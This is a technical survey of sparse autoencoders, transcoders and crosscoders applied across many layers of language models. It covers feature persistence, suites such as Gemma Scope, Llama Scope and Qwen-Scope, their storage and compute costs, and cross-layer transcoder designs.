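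The method failed in the early layers, where almost no paired latents had the same explanation until about layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. Their dictionaries for layers 0 to 4 had average L0 values from 59 to 141, and choosing dictionaries with more similar values improved the results. But the values for layers 5 to 9 were all between 68 and 73, so uneven sparsity is probably not the only cause. The researchers also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their explanations hard to compare. It is therefore unclear whether features change faster in the early layers or are just harder to match there.

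As a further test, the researchers skipped one layer of the model. They encoded the stream with that layer's dictionary, replaced each latent with its partner at the next layer, and decoded the result as the next layer's output. Beyond layer 10 this did little damage, but reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching worked about as well there. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the similarity of neighbouring streams than for the correctness of the pairs.

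The Gemma Scope dictionaries share a random seed, which may explain some of the similarity, but the seed did not keep matching latents in the same positions. When Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by position alone, the weights within each pair differed much more than they did after matching.

The studies seem to disagree about later layers. Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover there, while Laptev and colleagues found that more latents carried over. The studies used different models and different tests. Laptev and colleagues required only that a latent's closest match be active on the same token, not that the two behave almost identically. They also sampled latents that were active on real text, so common latents counted more than rare ones. If common features persist across more layers than rare ones, both results could be right.

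Persistence matters when trying to change a model's behaviour through its latents. When Laptev and colleagues tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from writing about scientific concepts, weakening related latents across several layers worked better than intervening at a single layer. When they tried to strengthen a topic, intervening at many layers usually made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

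### One autoencoder trained on every layer

Matching separate dictionaries always risks pairing the wrong latents. Lawson and colleagues avoided this by training a single TopK autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. The same latent can then fire at any layer. This takes about as much compute as training a separate autoencoder for each layer on the same number of tokens. They mainly used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and allowed 32 active latents for each token at each layer.

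On a single prompt, most latents were active at only one layer, and that layer could change from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, most were active at several layers. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward.

The researchers measured how widely a latent's activity spreads across layers by treating it as a distribution over layer numbers and calculating the variance. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. The variance is 0 on each token but 9 over both tokens together. If the latent fired equally at both layers on every token, the variance would be 9 on each token and 9 over both together.

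In the real models, the layer where a latent was active varied much less on a single token than over all tokens, with a variance on the order of 1% to 10% as large. A latent's variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, so individual latents were spread over a large part of the network.

The low figure for single tokens is compatible with the finding that features last about five layers. For a single token, a latent that is equally active at five consecutive layers has a variance of 2. If different tokens activate it in different parts of a 24-layer network, so that its total activity is spread evenly, the variance over all tokens is about 48. The ratio is then 4%, well within the range that Lawson and colleagues report. Their plots for single prompts are stronger evidence that latents switch off quickly. Even in these plots, TopK may exaggerate the effect,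 because a latent drops out whenever 32 others are stronger, even if its direction is still present in the stream.

Alternatively, the model may keep a feature but gradually change its direction, so that different latents pick it up at different layers. The researchers tested this with the tuned lens, an existing method that learns a transformation from each layer's stream to the last layer's. As they expected, translating the vectors before encoding them made latents spread over more layers on a single token. But the spread over all tokens fell to between 37% and 41% of the total. A simple change of direction from layer to layer therefore doesn't seem to explain the results.

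Reconstruction quality also varied between models. At the same settings, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.1 for the Pythia autoencoders, 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 for Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.48, a large increase. The clearest results on persistence therefore come from small models.

### The share of features in one layer

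None of these four comparisons measures what fraction of a model's features one layer captures. Measuring that would require nearly complete dictionaries for every layer and a rule for deciding when latents at different layers represent the same feature. Existing dictionaries are far from complete, and a feature that counts as persisting across layers under one rule can count as a series of new features under another.

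A rough calculation can still show what persistence implies. Suppose each layer of a 26-layer model has N features and each feature lasts for five layers. One fifth of the features at each new layer are then new, and the whole model has

N + 25 × N/5 = 6N

features. One layer would hold about a sixth of them. If half the features at each layer were new in a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small, the total would be N + 11 × N/2 = 6.5N, and one layer would hold about 15%. Both calculations assume that a feature never returns after it disappears. The results of Lawson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can turn up at different depths on different tokens, in which case the totals would be lower and one layer's share higher.

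The number of distinct concepts probably grows much more slowly than the number of layers, so separate dictionaries for every layer will repeat one another to some extent. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) lists this redundancy as a drawback of separate dictionaries, along with the compute needed to train them.

A dictionary for one layer can also include a concept but miss most of the tokens on which the model uses it. If a latent for panic fires at layer 3 on one token, layer 6 on another and layer 9 on a third, a dictionary for layer 6 may well include panic but would detect it on only one of the three tokens. That may be enough for compiling a list of concepts, but someone monitoring a model for deception would miss two cases out of three if the latent for deception fired in the same pattern.

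If researchers can study a second layer, one far from the first is likely to add the most information. Layers 12 and 14 of Gemma 2 2B are close enough that many of their latents should match, so agreement between them is only weak evidence about the beginning and end of the network.

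## What does it take to train dictionaries for every layer?

Training dictionaries for a whole network takes the compute needed for one dictionary multiplied by the number of layers and by the number of sites in each layer. Google DeepMind did this for two of its open Gemma 2 models in 2024 and published the result as Gemma Scope, so that researchers without its computing resources could study every layer. Most of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope have far fewer features than those that Anthropic and OpenAI trained for a single layer.

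### What Gemma Scope contains

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each attention dictionary takes the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the attention layer's final matrix mixes them. For Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, they trained dictionaries only for the residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34.

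Every site in the 2B model has one dictionary of 16,384 latents and one of 65,536, and every site in the 9B model has one of 16,384 and one of 131,072. That makes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 dictionaries for the smaller model and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 for the larger. Together they account for nearly all of the "more than 400" in the main release. Most come in several versions with different L0 values, which bring the total to over 2,000.

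DeepMind's main release has more than 30 million latents spread over two whole networks. Anthropic's widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about as many at a single layer, 34 million, though only 12 million were live. Many of DeepMind's latents probably overlap, since neighbouring layers share features and a narrow and a wide dictionary for the same site describe the same activations.

DeepMind spread the latents unevenly. It trained dictionaries with about a million latents at only three layers of each model (5, 12 and 19 in the 2B model and 9, 20 and 31 in the 9B model), and only for the residual stream. These six dictionaries hold about a fifth of all the latents. The most detailed coverage is again near the middle of the network, where layer 12 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one also have dictionaries at every doubling of width from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, for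 studying feature splitting.

A researcher who doesn't find a concept in one dictionary may find it in a wider one. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma, a dictionary with 131,072 live latents has latents for concepts that occur as rarely as about once in 131,000 tokens, and a million-latent dictionary has them for concepts eight times rarer. Researchers can check a wider dictionary at layer 20 of the 9B model, but not at layer 15, where none is available.

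### Storage, parameters and compute

Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrowest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Each residual stream vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site take up

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or about 100 tebibytes (TiB). The 9B model has 126 sites, so it needs roughly 13 pebibytes (PiB), where one PiB is 1,024 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues give about 17 PiB for all the sites in both models. The longer training runs, the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

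Without stored activations, the language model must run again for every new dictionary. The researchers calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain a dictionary later with a different sparsity. If they had known all their settings in advance, they could have trained the dictionaries while the model was running and stored much less.

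Reading the saved activations back fast enough is also difficult. Each training step takes very little time because a sparse autoencoder is so shallow, so training just one for the 9B model means reading more than a gibibyte of activations per second. DeepMind had many training jobs share servers that read each batch from disk once and sent it to all of them.

The dictionaries themselves are also large. One with 131,072 latents for the residual stream of the 9B model has an encoder and a decoder matrix, with a total of

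2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 0.94 billion

parameters. The 42 layers together need about 39 billion, more than four times as many as the language model has. That covers one site, one width and one level of sparsity. The whole suite has hundreds of billions of parameters.

One training step for a dictionary of this width took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, with a batch of 4,096 vectors. Eight billion tokens make about 2 million batches, so training one dictionary took about a day. At that rate, training one for each of the 126 sites would take about four months on the same eight chips. Lieberum and colleagues say the whole project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

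A dictionary with a million latents would be eight times as wide as one with 131,072 and would train on twice as many tokens, so it would take about 16 times the compute. Training one at every site in the 9B model alone would have meant training roughly 950 billion parameters.

### How accuracy varies by site and text

At a similar FVU, reconstructing the residual stream raised Gemma's prediction loss more than reconstructing the attention or MLP output, probably because a sublayer's output is usually a small part of the stream. For example, if an MLP output has 5% of the stream's variance and both dictionaries have an FVU of 0.2, the error in the MLP output equals 1% of the stream's variance and the error in the stream equals 20%. A small increase in loss from reconstructing a sublayer's output is therefore weaker evidence of a good dictionary than the same increase from reconstructing the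 residual stream.

Errors also depend on how much text comes before a token. In the middle layer of the 9B model, errors started near zero and rose sharply over the first few tokens. Errors for attention outputs were nearly flat after about 100 tokens, while those for MLP outputs peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The researchers guess that attention has more information to process as the text gets longer, while MLPs mostly process short phrases. A test on short passages could therefore make a dictionary look better than it is on long ones.

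The type of text also matters. Of the collections the researchers tried, the dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The researchers suspect this is because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text, though they didn't retrain on other languages to check. Having a dictionary at every layer doesn't help, because they all learned from the same kind of text.

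DeepMind also trained one set of transcoders, for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, these transcoders raised the loss more than the MLP output dictionaries did, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the reverse. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including the different design of Gemma's MLPs and a mistake in one of the two implementations.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, DeepMind released a second suite, for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for the same three sites in every layer of both the base and chat models. The first suite had covered only three layers of its 27B model.

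Each site has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, with L0 targets of 10 and 100. Four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have dictionaries in four widths, with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Dictionaries with a million latents are again available only for the residual stream at these layers. For one combination of width and L0 there, the researchers also trained dictionaries with different random seeds, which should help separate a model's features from accidents of training.

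Lieberum and colleagues had set the strength of the sparsity penalty and accepted whatever L0 resulted. McDougall and colleagues instead chose a target L* and penalised deviations from it:

penalty = λ × (2 / L*) × (L0 − L*)²

If the target L0 is 100, an L0 of 110 adds 2λ to the loss and an L0 of 150 adds 50λ. Dictionaries at different layers should be easier to compare if training brings their L0 values close to the targets. Balagansky and colleagues could not match latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, and they partly blamed uneven L0 values.

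A second penalty targets latents that fire too often. JumpReLU makes this fairly simple, because training can estimate the slope of a single latent's frequency the same way it estimates the slope of L0. In the residual stream dictionaries, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens in a sample of 50,000 passages, while the first suite still had a small cluster of very frequent latents. It is less clear whether the penalty makes the dictionaries more faithful. Frequent latents scored only slightly lower for interpretability, and if the model represents some properties on a large share of tokens, the dictionary has to describe them with several rarer latents.

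The researchers also used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. They trained a few dictionaries further on a loss that includes the change in the model's predictions, which favours latents that matter for the output over those that only improve the reconstruction. In Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and higher L0 values improved accuracy without much effect on interpretability. Delta loss was again highest for the residual stream.

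*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's post announcing the release, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters. The first suite needed about a fifth as much storage. These totals cover the whole release, which also includes models that span several layers.

### Suites for other model families

Outside Google, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It covered the same three sites as Gemma Scope and added transcoders. With four kinds of dictionary, 32 layers and two widths, that makes 4 × 32 × 2 = 256. It trained with TopK at K = 50 and then switched to a fixed threshold. Unlike Gemma Scope, it has the same two widths at every layer, but neither is larger than 131,072 latents.

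Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models followed in 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, but only the residual stream. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. The suite has 544 dictionaries, with two levels of sparsity per layer. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so its dictionaries of 81,920 latents have about 54 billion parameters in total at each level of sparsity. Leaving out the attention and MLP outputs cuts the work by about two thirds, but users can't see which sublayer added a feature to the stream.

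*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers all three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B. In the 1.7B model, dictionaries for the residual stream and the MLP preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in layers 2 to 4 and gradually improved after that. A study of the middle layer alone would have missed this dip. The researchers suggest that features mix more strongly in layers 2 to 4, but they didn't test this.

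| Suite | Models | Coverage | Widths at every covered layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All layers, three sites | 16,000 and 66,000 (2B); 16,000 and 131,000 (9B) |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers, three sites | 33,000 and 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All layers, three sites | 16,000 and 262,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All layers, residual stream | 33,000 to 131,000, depending on the model |
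| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He, Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | All layers, three sites | 16,000 and 66,000 for the 1.7B model |

The easiest site to reconstruct differs between suites. The residual stream had the highest delta loss in both Gemma suites, but He, Shu and colleagues found that residual stream dictionaries generally did better than the others on every measure, including delta loss. He, Wang and colleagues got their worst results with attention outputs, which may be partly due to their measure. Their description of it resembles the older "loss recovered" score, which would tend to be low for attention outputs because removing one usually does little harm. That wouldn't explain the Llama result from He, Shu and colleagues, and the suites also differ in their models and training methods, so the Gemma pattern may not hold for language models in general.

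Accuracy figures from different suites aren't always comparable. The usual fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared error by the variance around the average activation, but He, Shu and colleagues divide by the squared length of the activation vector. If the average activation accounts for half of that squared length and the error equals 20% of it, their formula gives 80% of variance explained, while the usual one gives 60%, or an FVU of 0.4.

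### Using base-model dictionaries on chat models

Companies usually turn a base model into a chat model with further training. If that leaves most features in place, one set of dictionaries could work for both models, which would halve the compute needed to train them. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They trained dictionaries on the chat model at layers 9, 20 and 31 and compared them with the base-model dictionaries on 1,024 responses from the chat model. The base-model dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than those trained on the chat model.

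The gap in FVU was larger. The researchers suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. Base-model dictionaries would miss the new features, which would raise FVU but hardly affect the loss. This would be a serious limitation for anyone studying behaviour that only the chat model has.

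The comparison was also an easy test for the base-model dictionaries, because the chat-model dictionaries were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in the markers that separate the two sides of a conversation, not on real conversations. The result therefore doesn't show that a base-model dictionary would match one trained on real chats. Inserting a base-model dictionary also sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages, though not on the model's responses. The researchers explain that chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what users write, so delta loss is a poor measure of dictionary quality on those messages.

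He, Shu and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama, using real chat histories and residual stream dictionaries of both widths for all 32 layers. Only the last layer's dictionaries did significantly worse on the chat model. At layer 15, the wider dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and only 0.090 in the chat model. Predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors, so the researchers do not conclude that the dictionary suits the chat model better.

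The Llama dictionaries were trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, but they seem to work fairly well on longer texts too. Over the last 1,024 tokens of 8,192-token documents, their error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

For the Gemma 3 chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' dictionaries and trained them further on the chat models' responses to real users' prompts. This takes less training than starting from scratch. It also makes a chat model easier to compare with its base model, because each latent in the chat dictionary starts out as a particular latent in the base dictionary.

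### Training on less data

Another way to save compute is to train each dictionary on fewer activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test on Qwen3-8B in which a BatchTopK dictionary trained on a random selection of 5 million samples recovered 98.4% of the loss, compared with 98.9% for one trained on 500 million. The L0 values and interpretability scores were nearly the same. The unrecovered loss rose from 1.1% to 1.6%, so training on a hundredth of the data increased the damage to the model's predictions by nearly half. Neither the loss recovered nor the interpretability score measures how many rare concepts a dictionary missed, and a small sample would contain few or no examples of them.

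Dictionaries meant for a single kind of text can be trained on much less data. An individual developer's repository, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has a dictionary of 40,960 latents for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, trained on only 110 million tokens of coding text. The narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 36 times as many tokens. But according to the developer's notes, versions saved after 50 million tokens reconstruct the model's "thinking" text better than the final ones do, so the extra training on code seems to have made the dictionaries worse at other text.

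Storing and processing activations as 16-bit numbers, as He, Shu and colleagues did, takes half the space of the 32-bit format used by Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind. The DeepMind team found that running its finished dictionaries in 16 bits made a negligible difference, but it still trained them in 32 bits.

### Sharing a dictionary between neighbouring layers

The residual stream usually changes only a little from one layer to the next, so separate dictionaries for neighbouring layers learn many of the same features. Lawson and colleagues had trained one autoencoder on all the layers at once. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise that divides the layers into groups of similar ones and trains one dictionary per group.

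The researchers measured the distance between two layers as the angle between a token's residual stream vectors at those layers, divided by 180 degrees. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. They averaged it over 10 million tokens for every pair of layers, then used the averages to group the layers. Each layer starts as its own group, and each step merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other.

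To decide when to stop merging, they took the largest distance within each group and averaged it over the groups. In their tests, accuracy fell faster once this average passed about 0.2, or an angle of 36 degrees, so they used the smallest number of groups that kept the average below 0.2. For Pythia-160M, five groups gave 0.231 and six gave 0.179, so they chose six: layers 0 and 1, layer 2 alone, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. The last layer behaved differently from the others in every model and needed its own dictionary.

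Each group's dictionary trained on 1 billion tokens, the same number as a single-layer dictionary, using activations from a randomly chosen layer in the group. Grouping reduces the total compute from A + LT to A + GT, where A is the compute for generating activations, T is the compute for training one dictionary, L is the number of layers and G is the number of groups. For Pythia-1B, the total fell from 12.5 × 10¹⁸ to 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

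Compared with one dictionary per layer, grouping raised FVU by about 0.015. It also increased the damage to the model's predictions, raising the loss by about 0.62 percentage points more. A fairer comparison is with other ways of spending the same reduced budget, such as training a narrower dictionary for every layer:

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 6 | 9 | 6 |
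| Compute saved | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| FVU, grouped layers | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| FVU, narrower dictionaries | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Rise in loss, grouped layers | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Rise in loss, narrower dictionaries | 7.4% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

Grouping did better in all three models. The gain in FVU depended on choosing the groups carefully. Groups of nearly equal size had an FVU of 0.114, 0.145 and 0.189, about the same as the narrower dictionaries. Most of the gain in the model's predictions came from grouping itself. Groups of nearly equal size raised the loss by 5.4%, 6.0% and 6.6%, less than the carefully chosen groups did for Pythia-160M and only slightly more for the other two models. Latents from grouped and ordinary dictionaries had similar interpretability scores, though Ghilardi and colleagues tested only 64 latents from each dictionary. A shared dictionary also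 leaves fewer latents to explain and removes the need to match latents between layers within a group.

Sharing a dictionary between layers is likely to hurt rare features, which barely affect average accuracy. If a feature exists at only one layer in a group of four, it appears in a quarter as many of the training vectors as it would if that layer had its own dictionary, and it competes for latents with features from the other three layers. Dictionaries tend to learn common features first, so features found at only one layer are the most likely to be missed. Ghilardi and colleagues didn't test for this, and they tried the method only on the residual stream of models with up to 1 billion parameters. It may work less well for attention and MLP outputs, which aren't running totals and so are less likely to resemble those of the next layer.

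## How can one dictionary cover several layers?

One dictionary can cover several layers if each latent has a separate direction for every layer it describes. Training a separate dictionary for each layer has two drawbacks that making the dictionaries wider doesn't fix. A concept that stays in the residual stream gets a new latent at every layer, and a feature that several layers produce together never appears in one place.

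*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, illustrates the first drawback. Suppose two features are in the stream at five consecutive layers, and the MLPs in the third and fourth of these layers combine them into a third feature. Separate dictionaries would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents. A diagram of how the latents affect one another would need ten arrows just to show features persisting from one layer to the next. A shared dictionary would ideally have three latents and no such arrows.

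The Golden Gate Bridge example illustrates the second. Layer 10 writes one unit for any bridge, and layer 11 writes one unit for any San Francisco landmark. A latent that reads both outputs can add them and subtract 1, which gives 1 for the Golden Gate Bridge and 0 for the Brooklyn Bridge and Alcatraz, so this latent responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Transcoders and skip transcoders

A transcoder covers only one layer, but the most widely used multi-layer models build on it. It encodes the input x of an MLP into latent activations f, just as an autoencoder would, but its decoder predicts the MLP's output y:

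ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² while keeping the feature activations f sparse. An autoencoder represents what is in an activation vector, whereas a transcoder approximates a step of the model's computation.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to trace how features affect one another through MLPs. Ordinary autoencoders make this difficult. A latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through many neurons, and which neurons are on depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder takes the place of those neurons. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns and its rescaling of the stream fixed, the direct effect of latent i on the pre-activation of a later latent j is

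(activation of i) × (direction of i · encoder row of j).

If latent i has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1 to latent j's pre-activation.

Part of what an MLP does may be nearly linear, such as rotating or rescaling something already in the stream. Latents describe this part inefficiently because it is present on almost every token, while latents are supposed to fire rarely. A skip transcoder handles it with a separate matrix:

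ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The latents then only have to account for the rest. For a stream of n dimensions, the extra matrix has n² parameters, which adds about 3% to the parameter count of a transcoder with 16n latents.

McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. At a given L0, the skip connections lowered the FVU, both in these transcoders and in models that span several layers. L0 doesn't count the skip connection, though, so some of the improvement comes from computation that no latent describes.

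### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. In the basic version that Lindsey and colleagues describe, each layer l has its own encoder and decoder matrix, but all layers share one list of latent activations:

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_encˡ aˡ + b_enc)

âˡ = W_decˡ f + b_decˡ

Here aˡ is the model's activation vector at layer l, and âˡ is its reconstruction. A crosscoder latent for California therefore has one activation per token but can have a different direction at each layer. The single autoencoder that Lawson and colleagues trained on every layer instead gives each latent one direction and a separate activation at each layer. If a model keeps a feature but gradually changes its direction across layers, a crosscoder can represent it with one latent, while that autoencoder may need several.

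The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its directions. A latent with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 at each of four layers adds 4 to the penalty, as much as four separate latents in four ordinary dictionaries. This makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders. Alternatively, the penalty can join the four directions into one long vector and use its length, which is √4 = 2. This gives a better balance of error and sparsity over the whole network, but it also reduces the penalty for writing to extra layers.

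A latent in the basic version can read layer 15 to reconstruct layer 3, although nothing at layer 15 can have affected layer 3. That is acceptable for listing concepts but misleading for tracing causes, so there are also two causal forms:

| Form | Each latent reads from | Each latent writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All covered layers | All covered layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | The same layer and later ones |
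| Strictly causal | One layer | Only activations that the model computes after those the latent reads |

### Crosscoders compared with separate dictionaries

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. Training a crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute as training 18 autoencoders with F latents each, so the separate autoencoders have 18 times as many latents in total for the same compute.

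With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the separate autoencoders, because it didn't have to learn the same feature repeatedly. But it did worse with equal training compute, and at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much to reach the same loss.

This loss counts a latent again at every layer it writes to. When each latent was counted only once, the crosscoder described the whole network's activity far more concisely than ordinary autoencoders did at equal compute. A crosscoder therefore suits someone who wants a short description of the whole network, but someone studying one layer gets more from the same compute with an ordinary autoencoder. Researchers could also train separate dictionaries and group similar latents afterwards, but differences between training runs make that unreliable.

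The researchers tried two versions that use less compute. Weakly causal crosscoders were slightly less compute-efficient than separate autoencoders and slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal crosscoder, but they needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder to reach the same loss. The second version limited each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss fell fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so no intermediate width offered an especially good trade-off between compute and loss.

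Most crosscoder latents had their longest direction at one layer and gradually shorter ones on either side, and many extended over most of the network. The directions drifted from layer to layer, though less than expected by chance. In a related experiment, the researchers trained latents to read the stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Some latents represented features present only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. Features present in both often had rather different directions in the two places, so the drift may occur because MLPs pass features along while changing their direction.

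### Do crosscoder latents depend on several layers?

A latent can write to many layers while its own activation depends on only one or two. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured this by setting each layer's activations to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input and recording how much each latent's activation changed. For each latent, they divided the sum of the changes over all layers by the largest change. The result is 1 if the latent depends on one layer, and 8 if it depends equally on eight.

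Their crosscoders covered eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. The average latent scored only about 2, but it scored above 7 when the researchers applied the same formula to the lengths of the decoder directions, as earlier studies had in effect done.

A latent with a low score may still be correct, because a feature that persists in the stream can be detected by reading one layer, and every causal crosscoder works that way by design. But Demou and colleagues found that latents that depended on few layers tended to detect surface patterns such as digits, while latents that depended on many layers tended to detect concepts such as US states. Their crosscoders also did worse than per-layer autoencoders on probing tests, which check how well latents predict labelled properties of text.

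The researchers made two changes. They randomly hid whole layers from the encoder during training but still required the crosscoder to reconstruct them, so a latent that relied on one layer would often fail. They also stopped giving each layer independent weights. The encoder weight for coordinate j, latent i and layer l became

E(j, i, l) = Tr(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ),

where A, B and C are small matrices and Tr adds up the diagonal of their product. All latents share the layer matrices Cₗ, which makes it easier to learn patterns that extend across layers.

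The new crosscoders had 25% to 50% less squared error and beat the per-layer autoencoders on the probing tests. Their latents also depended on about twice as many layers as before, but this is weaker evidence because hiding layers during training directly encourages it. A language model judged 3 to 13 times as many latents to have a coherent meaning. The method's inventors reported these results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

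### One latent in a cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a strictly causal crosscoder that imitates all of a model's MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k = 1 to l,

where xˡ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer l reads, aˡ is the list of latent activations at that layer, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. With three layers, the predictions are

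ŷ¹ = W_dec¹→¹ a¹

ŷ² = W_dec¹→² a¹ + W_dec²→² a²

ŷ³ = W_dec¹→³ a¹ + W_dec²→³ a² + W_dec³→³ a³.

Suppose a latent for Copenhagen at layer 1 of a three-layer model has an activation of 2 on the token "Copenhagen". It reads the residual stream just before the first MLP and has three directions, **u**, **v** and **w**, one for each MLP output it helps predict. It adds 2**u** to the prediction for the first MLP, 2**v** to the second and 2**w** to the third. The activation is the same for all three because the latent reads the stream only once. A latent at layer 2 reads the stream after the first MLP has written to it, and adds to the second and third predictions. A latent at layer 3 adds only to the third.

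Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLTs for the two models had an average L0 of 88 and 235, respectively. When the largest CLT for the small model replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

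The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is shorter chains of latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them all with latents at layer 1. In graphs for one prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In another example, 61% of the influence on the output passed only through latents and not through reconstruction errors, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. Both kinds of model had 10 million latents in these comparisons, but the CLT had about nine times as many decoder parameters, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

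### The cost of writing to every later layer

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. For L layers, that is L(L + 1)/2 matrices, whereas per-layer transcoders need only L. A CLT therefore needs 6 decoder matrices for 3 layers and 666 for 36 layers.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 latents per layer, the decoders of a CLT have

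666 × 32,768 × 4,096 ≈ 89 billion

parameters, and the encoders have another 5 billion. The complete CLT is more than ten times as large as the language model. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents would have about 10 billion parameters.

The arithmetic grows more slowly if the software skips latents that are off. For each token of this model, an ordinary matrix multiplication would process about 22 million decoder columns and multiply nearly all of them by zero. With ten active latents per layer, only 10 × 666 = 6,660 columns need processing. Most of the remaining work is in the encoders, which still have to compute values for all 1.2 million latents. That number grows only in proportion to L. McDougall and colleagues report that sparse kernels, which skip the inactive latents, made the effective computation for their multi-layer models grow roughly linearly with the number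 of layers. The parameters still grow with the square of L, so they had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

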